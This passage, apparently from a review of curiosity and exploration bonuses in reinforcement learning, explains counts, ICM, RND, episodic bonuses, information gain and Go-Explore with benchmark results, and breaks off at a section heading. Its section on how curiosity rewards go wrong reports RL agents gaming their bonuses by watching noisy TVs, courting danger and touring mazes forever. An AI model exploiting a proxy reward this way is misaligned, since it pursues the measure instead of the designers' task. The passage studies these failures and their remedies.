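A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty in an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A bonus of 1/N would shrink faster, to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof that bonuses shrinking this quickly cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

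In the corridor with 20 junctions, an agent that turns at random for 1,024 episodes visits the first junction 1,024 times, the second about 512 times and the eleventh about once. Its next visit to the first junction earns a bonus of about 0.03, and its next visit to the eleventh earns about 0.7. A correct turn leads towards larger bonuses and a wrong turn ends the episode, so the bonus gives correct turns a positive advantage even though the agent has never reached the end. As the agent gets better at the early junctions, it visits the later ones more often and the largest bonuses move further down the corridor.

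Counting fails when the agent sees images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. The pseudo-count is

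N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training the model once on a screen raises the probability it assigns to that screen from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2, the same as the ordinary count for a screen that appeared twice in the first 100. If the probability rises only from 2% to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model had almost nothing left to learn about that screen. A new screen gets a high pseudo-count if it resembles many old ones.

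Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time the chicken got there, and then grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, but they were higher for common events than for rare ones.

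The researchers then gave agents a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count N̂ reaches 1. They tested the bonus on 60 Atari games with A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

### Prediction error

An agent can also reward itself for being surprised. The best-known version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. After each action, a network called the encoder turns the images from before and after the action into two short lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′), known as features. A second network, the forward model, predicts the new features from the old features and the action. The bonus is the size of its error:

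r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. The forward model then trains on the actual outcome, so the same event yields a smaller reward next time. The agent therefore seeks out actions whose results it can't yet predict.

The simplest version of this idea would predict the next image pixel by pixel. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent could never predict where each leaf will be, so it would keep getting a bonus for watching them, although they have nothing to do with the agent. To avoid this, ICM trains the encoder on a different task, in which a third network predicts from φ(s) and φ(s′) which action the agent took. Information about the leaves does not improve that prediction, so training does not push the encoder to represent them.

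Pathak and colleagues also want the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The training task does little to make the encoder represent these either, unless they help identify the agent's action. The method also doesn't remove randomness that the agent triggers. In one form of the noisy TV problem, a television shows a random picture each time the agent presses a button on the remote control, so every press can earn a bonus.

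One test used a maze of nine rooms in the 3D shooting game Doom, where agents received only a reward of 1 for finding a vest up to about 350 steps away. Agents with the curiosity bonus needed far fewer interactions to reach it. Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to get through a large part of the level and explored later levels much faster than an agent that started from scratch.

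### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept the prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, RND, starts with a neural network f whose parameters are random and never change. Given an image, f outputs a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f̂, trains on the images the agent sees and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus is

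r_int = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The second network's error is low on images like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. The agent seeks images unlike any it has seen.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or the capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find a good solution. Only the first is a sign of novelty. RND eliminates randomness as a cause because f always gives the same output for the same image, and it eliminates a lack of capacity because f̂ can have the same structure as f.

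The bonus would vanish everywhere if f̂ learned to copy f perfectly on all images, including new ones. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained f̂ mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit was high when it had seen few examples and fell as they added more, so it had not simply copied f.

The bonus can still fade too early over a long training run. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of two serious drawbacks of RND; the other is that RND depends on how the random network is initialised. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct another weakness, inconsistent bonuses, by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution instead of fixing them. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which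 may not be true of similar states.

Burda and colleagues also let the intrinsic return, which adds up the agent's exploration bonuses, continue across episodes. Suppose a player is about to try a difficult jump that might lead to a secret room. If the return stopped at "game over", a player who missed the jump would lose all future discoveries, so the safe choice would be not to try. In reality, the player can start again and lose only some time. The researchers still stopped the return from the game's own points at the end of each episode, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They trained the critic to predict the two returns separately and added the predictions together.

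### Novelty within an episode

Counts and RND compare each state with everything the agent has seen during training. This works when every episode takes place in the same maze. If each episode has a new maze, an agent that often visited the top left corner of earlier mazes gets little bonus for visiting it in the new one, even though the exit may be there. An episodic bonus instead measures novelty only within the current episode.

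Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, count an observation as new if it is more than a few steps away from anything in the agent's memory. They train a network to estimate the probability that the agent could get from one observation to another within k steps. The training data are pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, which they label as reachable if the two are close together in time and unreachable if they are far apart.

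At the start of an episode, the memory is empty. At each step, the network compares the current observation with everything in the memory and combines the results into a similarity score C between 0 and 1. The bonus is

r_int = α(b − C)

where α sets the scale and b is usually 0.5 or 1. With α = 1 and b = 0.5, a familiar place with C = 0.9 costs the agent 0.4, and an unfamiliar one with C = 0.1 earns it 0.4. If the bonus is high enough, the agent adds the observation to its memory. When episodes can end early, Savinov and colleagues prefer b = 1, which keeps the bonus from going below zero. Otherwise an agent in familiar surroundings could gain by ending the episode.

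Under this rule, an agent gets only a small bonus for changing channels on a television with a remote control, because each new picture is one button press away from the last. In randomly generated 3D mazes with a very sparse reward, agents with this bonus reached the goal at least twice as often as agents with ICM. With no task reward, they covered at least four times as much of the maze.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that three successful methods, RIDE, NovelD and AGAC, depended on a count of how often the agent has visited a state in the current episode. The methods' inventors had presented this count as a minor addition to each method's main bonus, such as the change in features between two steps or the change in the RND error. Without it, all three methods failed to learn in small grid worlds.

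Like other counts, the episodic count is useless when no two observations are the same. In the dungeon game MiniHack, the observation includes a clock, and NovelD failed completely when it counted whole observations. Counting only the agent's position solved a task with several rooms, and counting only the game's text messages solved a task called Freeze, but neither count solved both tasks.

E3B, the method that Henaff and colleagues proposed, learns features with ICM's task of guessing the action and then calculates

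r_int = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

The matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier states in the episode, where φ is a state's feature vector, plus a small constant on the diagonal that makes C invertible. Suppose each state has two features, the constant is 1, and the agent has seen nine states with features (1, 0). Then C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another state with features (1, 0) gives a bonus of 1/10, a state with features (0, 1) gives 1, and a mixture such as (0.6, 0.8) gives about 0.68. If every state had a feature of its own, the bonus would be roughly 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited that state in the current episode. The agent therefore looks for states whose features differ from those it has already seen in the episode. E3B outperformed the earlier methods across 16 MiniHack tasks without anyone choosing what to count.

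Episodic bonuses are not always better. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared them with global bonuses, which use all of training. In the main task, the agent crosses several rooms with lava walls and earns a reward only at the goal. In this comparison, both bonuses were based on counts of the agent's positions.

| Task | Number of different maps | Return with global bonus | Return with episodic bonus |
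|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Rooms with lava | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Rooms with lava | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Rooms with lava | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The task with corridors shows why an agent sometimes needs to remember earlier episodes. Suppose there are ten corridors, only one has a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent has no reason to try a different one. A global bonus runs out in the corridors the agent has already explored.

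The choice of what to count can matter as much as whether the count restarts each episode. When agents counted text messages instead of positions, with unlimited maps, they earned 0.99 in the rooms with lava using the global bonus and 0.59 using the episodic bonus. A message, unlike a position, means the same thing on every map. The researchers got the most reliable results by multiplying the two kinds of bonus, and their combination of E3B with RND solved most of the 16 MiniHack tasks.

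### Learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber's second proposal was to reward improvement in prediction. If eₙ is the model's error on some event before the agent learns from a new observation, and eₙ₊₁ is its error on the same event afterwards, the learning progress is

r_int = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

An agent can be rewarded for reducing its prediction error. If its error about how a door works falls from 0.8 to 0.5, its reward is 0.3. If it watches static on a screen and its error stays at 1, it gets no reward, however surprising the static is. It also gets none for things it already predicts perfectly. The agent therefore looks for things it can currently learn.

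The agent has to measure its error on the same event before and after each update, which takes a lot of computation. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do this in their setting, and a year later Burda and colleagues gave the same reason for choosing a different approach.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let p(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each possible account θ of how its world works, and p(θ|new) the probability after an observation. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

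r_int = Σ p(θ|new) · log [p(θ|new) / p(θ)]

Suppose the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Trying the handle shows which it is and earns the agent a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent had been 99% sure that the door was unlocked, it would earn about 0.01 if it was right and about 4.6 if it was wrong. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair earns nothing, because neither result changes its beliefs about the coin.

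Calculating this gain exactly is rarely possible with large neural networks, and it can be calculated only after the agent has acted. Caron and colleagues discuss an approximation that addresses both problems. The agent trains several models of its environment and calculates the expected gain from an action as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models each give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the two terms are equal and the expected gain is zero. If one model gives a door a 100% chance of opening and the other gives it 0%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. The expected gain is then 0.69, so the agent goes where its models' predictions differ.

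Caron and colleagues proved that the information gain fades to zero as the agent collects data, under fairly mild assumptions about its beliefs and the noise. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment. The fading can be very slow, however. For a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of an unknown function, they showed that the bonus shrinks with the number of observations n as

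n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of dimensions and α measures how smooth the environment is. With α = 1, halving the bonus takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in eight.

A bonus for immediate information gain also falls too quickly to guarantee enough exploration, because the gain from a single observation is never more than 1/N̂, as Bellemare and colleagues proved. An agent that maximises the sum of all its future gains avoids this problem, which is again the difference between exploring for immediate information and deep exploration.

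### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards the agent for being in a state where its actions make a difference. It is the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state,

r_int = I(a; s′ | s)

which measures how much one could tell about the action from its result. Suppose an agent in the maze picks one of its four moves at random. On an open square, each move leads to a different place, so the result reveals the action completely and the empowerment is log 4, or about 1.39. In a dead end, three of the moves leave the agent where it is, and the empowerment is only about 0.56. Static on a screen adds nothing, because the agent's actions do not affect it.

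An agent rewarded for empowerment avoids dead ends and prefers places where it has many options. This preference can conflict with exploration, since the exit may lie beyond a narrow passage. The reward also doesn't fade as the agent becomes familiar with a state, because an open square offers the same four options on the thousandth visit as on the first.

### Go-Explore

All the methods above reward the agent for exploring and leave the rest to the learning algorithm. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that this fails in two ways.

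One failure is called detachment. Suppose an agent with a count bonus explores half of a long passage on the left, then spends thousands of episodes in a passage on the right. By the time the right-hand passage stops yielding bonuses, the agent's policy may no longer include the route to the unexplored half of the left one. The agent has already collected most of the bonus from the squares along that route, so too little remains to lead it back.

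The other failure is derailment. The agent has to get back to the edge of the explored area before it can explore further, but its random exploratory actions can take it off the route. If the edge is 100 steps away and the agent has a 5% chance of leaving the route at each step, it arrives 0.6% of the time.

The method introduced in *Go-Explore* (2019) avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached and how it reached them. The agent picks a place from the archive, favouring promising ones, and returns there without exploring on the way. It then explores from that point and adds any new places it finds. If it finds a better route to a known place, it replaces the old route. To keep the archive small, the method shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place. In the simplest version, the agent explores by taking random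 actions and needs no intrinsic reward.

The easiest way to return to an earlier state is to save the simulator's state and reload it. Each route found this way is a fixed list of actions, which works only if the game behaves exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy by reinforcement learning, with randomness added to the game. For environments that an agent cannot reload, Ecoffet and colleagues describe a version that learns a policy for returning.

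Another experiment compared Go-Explore with a count bonus on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. The agent was rewarded only for success, and two of the four shelves had latched doors. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. The agent with the count bonus also found none, although it used the same division into places as Go-Explore and trained on 50 times as many frames. It received a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Go-Explore found a way to reach every shelf, and the policies from its second phase succeeded in 99% of trials.

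The comparison supports derailment as the explanation, although the count-based agent had to learn a policy as it explored, while Go-Explore could reload a saved state.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, researchers measured progress in exploration mainly by Montezuma's Revenge, where an average human player scores 4,753 points. The table gives mean scores reported by Burda and colleagues and by Ecoffet and colleagues.

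| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,700 |
| PPO with no bonus (2018) | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for prediction error (2018) | 400 |
| PPO with RND (2018) | 8,152 |
| Best result before Go-Explore | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game (2020) | 1,731,645 |

With pseudo-counts, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points. RND agents often found 22 of the rooms after about two billion frames of training. Even with no reward from the game, RND agents found more than half of the rooms.

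RND did not solve the level reliably, because finishing it requires planning ahead. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the agent must get through the last two doors. It therefore has to leave two of the easier doors closed, although opening them would earn an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is enough for local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

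The highest score in the table came from a version of Go-Explore that received the agent's coordinates, room, level and keys instead of working from the screen alone. It beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Ecoffet and colleagues found that the main limit on its score was the time allowed for a game. Without this extra information, Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall, slightly above the human average. Earlier methods had scored nothing on that game under the same test conditions.

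Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, beat the average human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark. It combined an episodic bonus with RND and learned how much to explore at different stages of training. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that its tests were easier, because the games were mostly deterministic. Their own tests used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

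### Whether the gains carried over to other games

The agents that earned these scores differed in much more than their bonuses. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, gave the same Q-learning agent, Rainbow, different bonuses and trained each version for 200 million frames. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and used the same settings on other games.

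The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often more, while epsilon-greedy exploration did badly. The pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000, which was as good as the newer methods. On five of the six games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy did much better. On easier games, pseudo-counts made the agent worse on all but one, and RND and ICM at best matched epsilon-greedy.

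Taïga and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms. They warn in the expanded version of their paper, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), that good results on a single domain may have obscured the real pace of progress. Evidence from Burda and colleagues also supports their suspicion. A random agent finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge once every few hundred thousand steps, and several agents with no special exploration method reach about 2,500 points. Part of the difficulty for early agents was therefore learning from a reward they had already found.

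The comparison was somewhat unfair to RND, however, because the agents trained for about a tenth as long as in the original experiments, and Taïga and colleagues left out supporting techniques that had been critical to its performance. In the original experiments, RND greatly outperformed plain PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture (1,859 points against 0) and Private Eye (8,666 against 105). It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent scored on Pitfall. A bonus can therefore help a lot in a game where the agent otherwise finds almost no reward, but this doesn't make it a good default.

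### Recent comparisons

In more recent tests, no single bonus has worked best. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) added four kinds of intrinsic reward to PPO in small grid worlds with sparse rewards: visit counts, ICM, a reward for policy entropy, and DIAYN, which trains the agent to learn skills that are easy to tell apart. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, with five runs per setting.

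When agents received a simple code for each grid square in view, those rewarded using visit counts learned fastest in all four worlds. ICM came second, probably because it first has to train its own models. Plain PPO, the entropy reward and DIAYN all struggled in the hardest world, where the agent must find a key and open a door in a 16 × 16 grid.

The ranking changed when the agent saw the same worlds as colour images. The researchers then had to count compressed versions of the images, and these counts did badly in most worlds, as did ICM. The entropy reward was slightly ahead in two of the worlds, since it depends only on the agent's choice of actions and doesn't require recognising states. DIAYN did worse than plain PPO with both kinds of observation. Its reward favours states that identify the current skill, and the agent can often earn it by staying in a familiar corner.

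Counting visits is therefore hard to beat when the designer can define the states. Much of the work since 2016 has tried to replace counts where nobody can define them, and Kayal and colleagues' image results suggest that this part of the problem is still unsolved even in very simple worlds.

Planning may help an agent make better use of a bonus. Caron and colleagues had their agent use its models to imagine several steps ahead and trained its policy on the imagined task rewards and information gains. On tasks with sparse rewards, it did substantially better than the other methods they tested.

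## How curiosity rewards go wrong

A curiosity bonus is itself a proxy. Designers want the agent to explore where exploring helps with the task, but the bonus is based on something easier to calculate, such as prediction error or how often the agent has visited a state. An agent can therefore collect a large bonus without exploring usefully.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

Suppose a screen in the maze shows one of eight pictures, chosen at random each time the agent looks. Even after the agent has learned the eight pictures and their probabilities, every look yields log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, because each picture has a probability of 1/8. But the information gain is zero, because the picture doesn't change the agent's beliefs about how the screen works.

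In the noisy TV problem, an agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a screen of random images. It receives the same 3 bits of surprise on the millionth look as on the hundredth. If the bonus has a weight β of 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth about 3, while reaching the exit is worth at most 1.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this problem with a simulated television. Agents had to cross a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the far end. Agents with no bonus never found the goal, while agents with a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. When the maze also had a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning became drastically slower, but some agents that trained for long enough still learned to reach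 the goal consistently. Whether an agent stays stuck depends partly on the weight of the bonus, β. In the example with eight pictures, leaving through a nearby exit becomes the better policy once β is below about 0.003.

Savinov and colleagues put the television in the lower right quarter of the agent's view, so the agent could not walk away from it. In three versions, a special action switched the television to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In the other two, the television showed static, which changed at every step in one version and only when the agent used the special action in the other. The table gives the average reward in randomly generated mazes, where each visit to the goal earned 10.

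| Television | PPO, no bonus | PPO with ICM | PPO with reachability bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 40.5 |
| 3 pictures | 6.5 | 3.8 | 20.5 |
| 10 pictures | 8.3 | 4.7 | 17.8 |
| 30 pictures | 6.3 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Static, changes at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| Static, changes on request | 6.1 | 5.7 | 12.5 |

Without a television, ICM's bonus for prediction error helped slightly. With one, agents with ICM did worse on average than agents with no bonus in all five versions, though they still sometimes reached the goal. The reachability bonus, which compares each view with a memory of the current episode, stayed well ahead but lost between a third and two thirds of its value. Distraction did not cause all of that loss, because the score of an agent with a bonus based on its true coordinates, which the television could not affect, also fell from 54.3 to about 35. The screen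 covered a quarter of the view, which probably made the maze harder for every agent to navigate.

Noise can also come from a game's ordinary rules. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. Burda and colleagues found that their agent with a bonus for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, which explains why it scored far less than agents with no bonus.

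### Noise that the agent can trigger

ICM's features are meant to leave out noise that doesn't help identify the agent's action. But if one action changes a TV's channel, a new picture is good evidence that the agent took that action, so the features keep information about the picture.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested several bonuses against noise of this kind. In a small grid world, an action that otherwise did nothing replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an added action showed random photographs instead of the game. RND explored poorly in the grid world when the noise was available, and both RND and ICM were vulnerable to the noise in the two games.

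RND fails when every press produces a picture the agent has never seen, because the agent keeps earning the bonus for new pictures. Its target network always gives the same output for the same image, so with only eight pictures, the second network would soon learn all eight outputs and the bonus would fade. An ensemble, which rewards disagreement between several models, resisted the noise in the grid world but not in the games. The ensemble did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

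Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through a maze robbing banks, which move to random places each time the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent trained only on ICM's bonus kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite on the way.

Curiosity rewards can also distract agents with events that aren't random. In the 3D mazes of Savinov and colleagues, the standard set of actions included firing a gun, which was useless for finding the goal. Agents with ICM learned to fire at the walls until they ran out of ammunition. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) explains that the result of a shot is predictable in principle, but predicting it was too hard for the agent's model. When the researchers removed the reward for the goal, agents with ICM covered less than half as much of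 the maze as agents with no bonus, which in this case moved at random. Removing the gun hardly helped. The agents then tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the whole view.

### Subtracting the noise

Learning progress was the first proposed remedy. It pays nothing for random pictures, but it is expensive to measure with large networks.

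Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a cheaper method. Their network predicts the next observation and also how much that observation will vary. The bonus is

r_int = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − w · Σσ̂²

where μ̂ is the predicted observation, Σσ̂² is the sum of the predicted variances of its parts, and w is a weight. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The best prediction is 5, the squared error is always 25, and the variance is also 25. With w = 1, the agent earns nothing for looking at this pixel once the network has learned how noisy it is.

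The network must not be able to call everything noisy, so it learns by minimising

error² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

A larger predicted variance lowers the first term and raises the second. If λ is 1, the best value for σ̂² is the average squared error. If λ is 0.1, the best value is ten times the average squared error, so the network overestimates the noise.

Agents with this bonus explored the grid world almost as well with the noise as without it. In Mario, this bonus was the only method that did not fail badly when the television showed random pixels. However, the results depended heavily on λ. In one set of grid-world tests, agents with λ = 0.1 found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it, while agents with λ = 1 found 85 without it and 5 with it. The predicted variance is also least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent should go. If the network wrongly predicts that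 a new room will be noisy, the bonus no longer encourages the agent to enter.

Another remedy is to remember earlier surprises. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) adds such a memory to RND and rewards the agent when its surprise is unusual. The test was a 3D maze in which the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. Both RND and the version with memory still gave their highest bonuses for watching. The version with memory scored 0.9 and was the only curiosity method to beat PPO with no bonus, which scored 0.85. When noise is always available, a remedy may do little more than keep curiosity from harming performance.

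### Variety that does not matter

The clock that made NovelD fail in MiniHack was perfectly predictable, so it caused a different problem, which estimating noise would not solve. NovelD multiplies its main bonus by 1 the first time the agent sees a state in an episode and by 0 after that. Because the clock advances at every step, an agent that stands still for 100 steps sees 100 different observations, and the multiplier is 1 every time. The multiplier therefore no longer distinguishes new places from old ones.

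Henaff and colleagues expect the same problem outside games. A household robot's camera might record a clock, a television and trees moving outside the window, so no two images would be identical.

Counting only positions avoids the clock problem, but it worked only on the nine MiniHack tasks that mainly required navigating rooms. It failed on all seven tasks that required a skill, such as using a magical object. Counting text messages showed the opposite pattern.

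E3B learns what to ignore by guessing the agent's action, the same task ICM uses. The clock advances by one whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help with the guess and the features can leave it out. E3B did significantly worse with features from a random network than with these learned ones. In realistic scans of homes that the agents had not seen in training, E3B revealed more of each home than ICM, RND or NovelD. The guessing task works well for filtering out clocks and trees, but the features still include the channel because the agent can change it.

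### Danger as novelty

Once RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive. Rarity could make the bonus for these states much larger. For example, suppose an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge has been beside the skull a hundredth as often as it has been on the ladder. A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, would be ten times as large beside the skull. RND's bonus also rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and even when it lost a life.

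Death only weakly deters a curiosity-driven agent. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone and counted rewards after a game ended toward the return. The agents learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start, where they could already predict everything. An agent has this incentive only while its current location offers more novelty than the start.

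The opposite bonus, which rewards the agent for avoiding surprise, can also fail. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, note that it suits environments where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe environment the agent may just stare at a wall. A more direct remedy is to include a penalty for damage in the task reward. The skulls did little harm because losing a life in a video game hardly matters, but a robot that approached machinery in the same way would cause expensive damage.

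### When exploring forever is the best policy

An agent can also explore new places and still do the task badly. Suppose a maze has 100 squares and the agent receives 0.05 for each square it has not yet visited in the current episode. The exit is 12 steps away and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, going straight there gives a discounted return of about 1.45, including the bonuses on the way. Visiting all the other squares first, without repeating any, gives about 3.5. To maximize its return, the agent should therefore tour the maze in every episode, even after it has found the exit thousands of times. The bonuses reset each episode, so more training makes the agent better at touring.

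Savinov and colleagues saw a mild case of this. On a task where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, the agent with a bonus for covering ground scored 8.97, against 9.41 for PPO alone. The agent with the bonus sometimes ran around too much and failed to collect all the good objects.

The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero during training, but the designer has to guess when the agent has explored enough. If the bonus disappears before the agent finds the exit, it hasn't helped, and if it lasts too long, the agent may still be exploring when training stops. Information gain removes the need to guess because it fades by itself, though Caron and colleagues showed that it can fade very slowly.

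### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping offers a stronger guarantee. Ordinary potentials depend only on the current state, so they can't capture novelty, which depends on where the agent has been. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) extends this guarantee to potentials that can depend on anything, including the agent's history, in tasks that have an end. It also gives a way to convert any intrinsic reward into this form.

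Such a conversion could, for example, subtract all the agent's bonuses on its last step. Without discounting, an agent in the maze above that collects 0.05 for each of the 99 squares it visits before the exit would then lose 4.95. The bonuses add up to zero for every route, so a tour has no advantage over going straight to the exit.

The bonus can still help during training because the deduction that cancels it comes later. Until the critic learns to predict that deduction, the agent favors new squares. An agent that predicted it from the start would behave as if there were no bonus.

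Because of discounting, cancelling a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier when γ = 0.99 requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large. A sudden loss of this size could easily disrupt training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced generalized reward matching, in which later deductions cancel earlier bonuses but need not all come at the end. This method covers every bonus that potential-based shaping can produce.

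The guarantee ensures that an agent with an optimal policy is not hacking the bonus, but it does not cover an agent that is still learning or has got stuck. The results so far are also modest. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how bonuses for counts, entropy and curiosity changed the behaviour of PPO agents in grid worlds, and found that a reward-matching correction reduced some of the reward hacking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes a version called ADOPS that needs fewer assumptions, and reports that it performed best among methods with this guarantee in one difficult environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ADOPS also works when the intrinsic return depends on the agent's actions.

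### Paying for knowledge that is useful

Lidayan and colleagues first ask how an ideal agent would explore. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), which treats learning as part of the task. Its state includes where the agent is now and everything it has observed so far. The best policy in a BAMDP is therefore the best way to learn, given the agent's initial beliefs.

The value of such a state is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing, plus the value of information, which is the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. Searching an empty part of the maze has positive value because it leaves fewer places where the exit could be. Watching television, whether static or an informative programme, has no value if nothing on it helps the agent earn more reward. An agent rewarded for information gain might watch a long documentary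 that teaches it a great deal and never look for the exit.

Their remedy is a potential that depends on the whole training history. Suppose the potential is 0.01 times the number of different squares the agent has ever visited, in a maze of 100 squares. After it has visited 50, a step onto a new square pays

0.99 × 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.0049

and a step onto a familiar one pays

0.99 × 0.50 − 0.50 = −0.005

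New squares are therefore slightly better. Once the agent has visited all 100, every step pays −0.01, wherever it goes. A constant like this does not favour any policy over another. (This holds if the payments continue when the agent reaches the exit and starts again. Lidayan and colleagues treat training as one long run.)

They proved that the same happens with any potential that never falls and has an upper limit. The potential eventually stops changing, so no learning algorithm can settle on a policy that is best with the bonus but not without it. They converted ICM's bonus into this form to deal with the noisy TV problem, and designed another potential for Mountain Car, where it improved exploration and avoided reward hacking.

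The proof's guarantee covers the agent's final policy, but not the exploration before it. If a potential added up prediction errors until it reached a limit, an agent could reach that limit by watching television. It would then stop watching, but it would have used up the whole bonus, perhaps without finding the exit.

### Why some curious agents skip the most informative action

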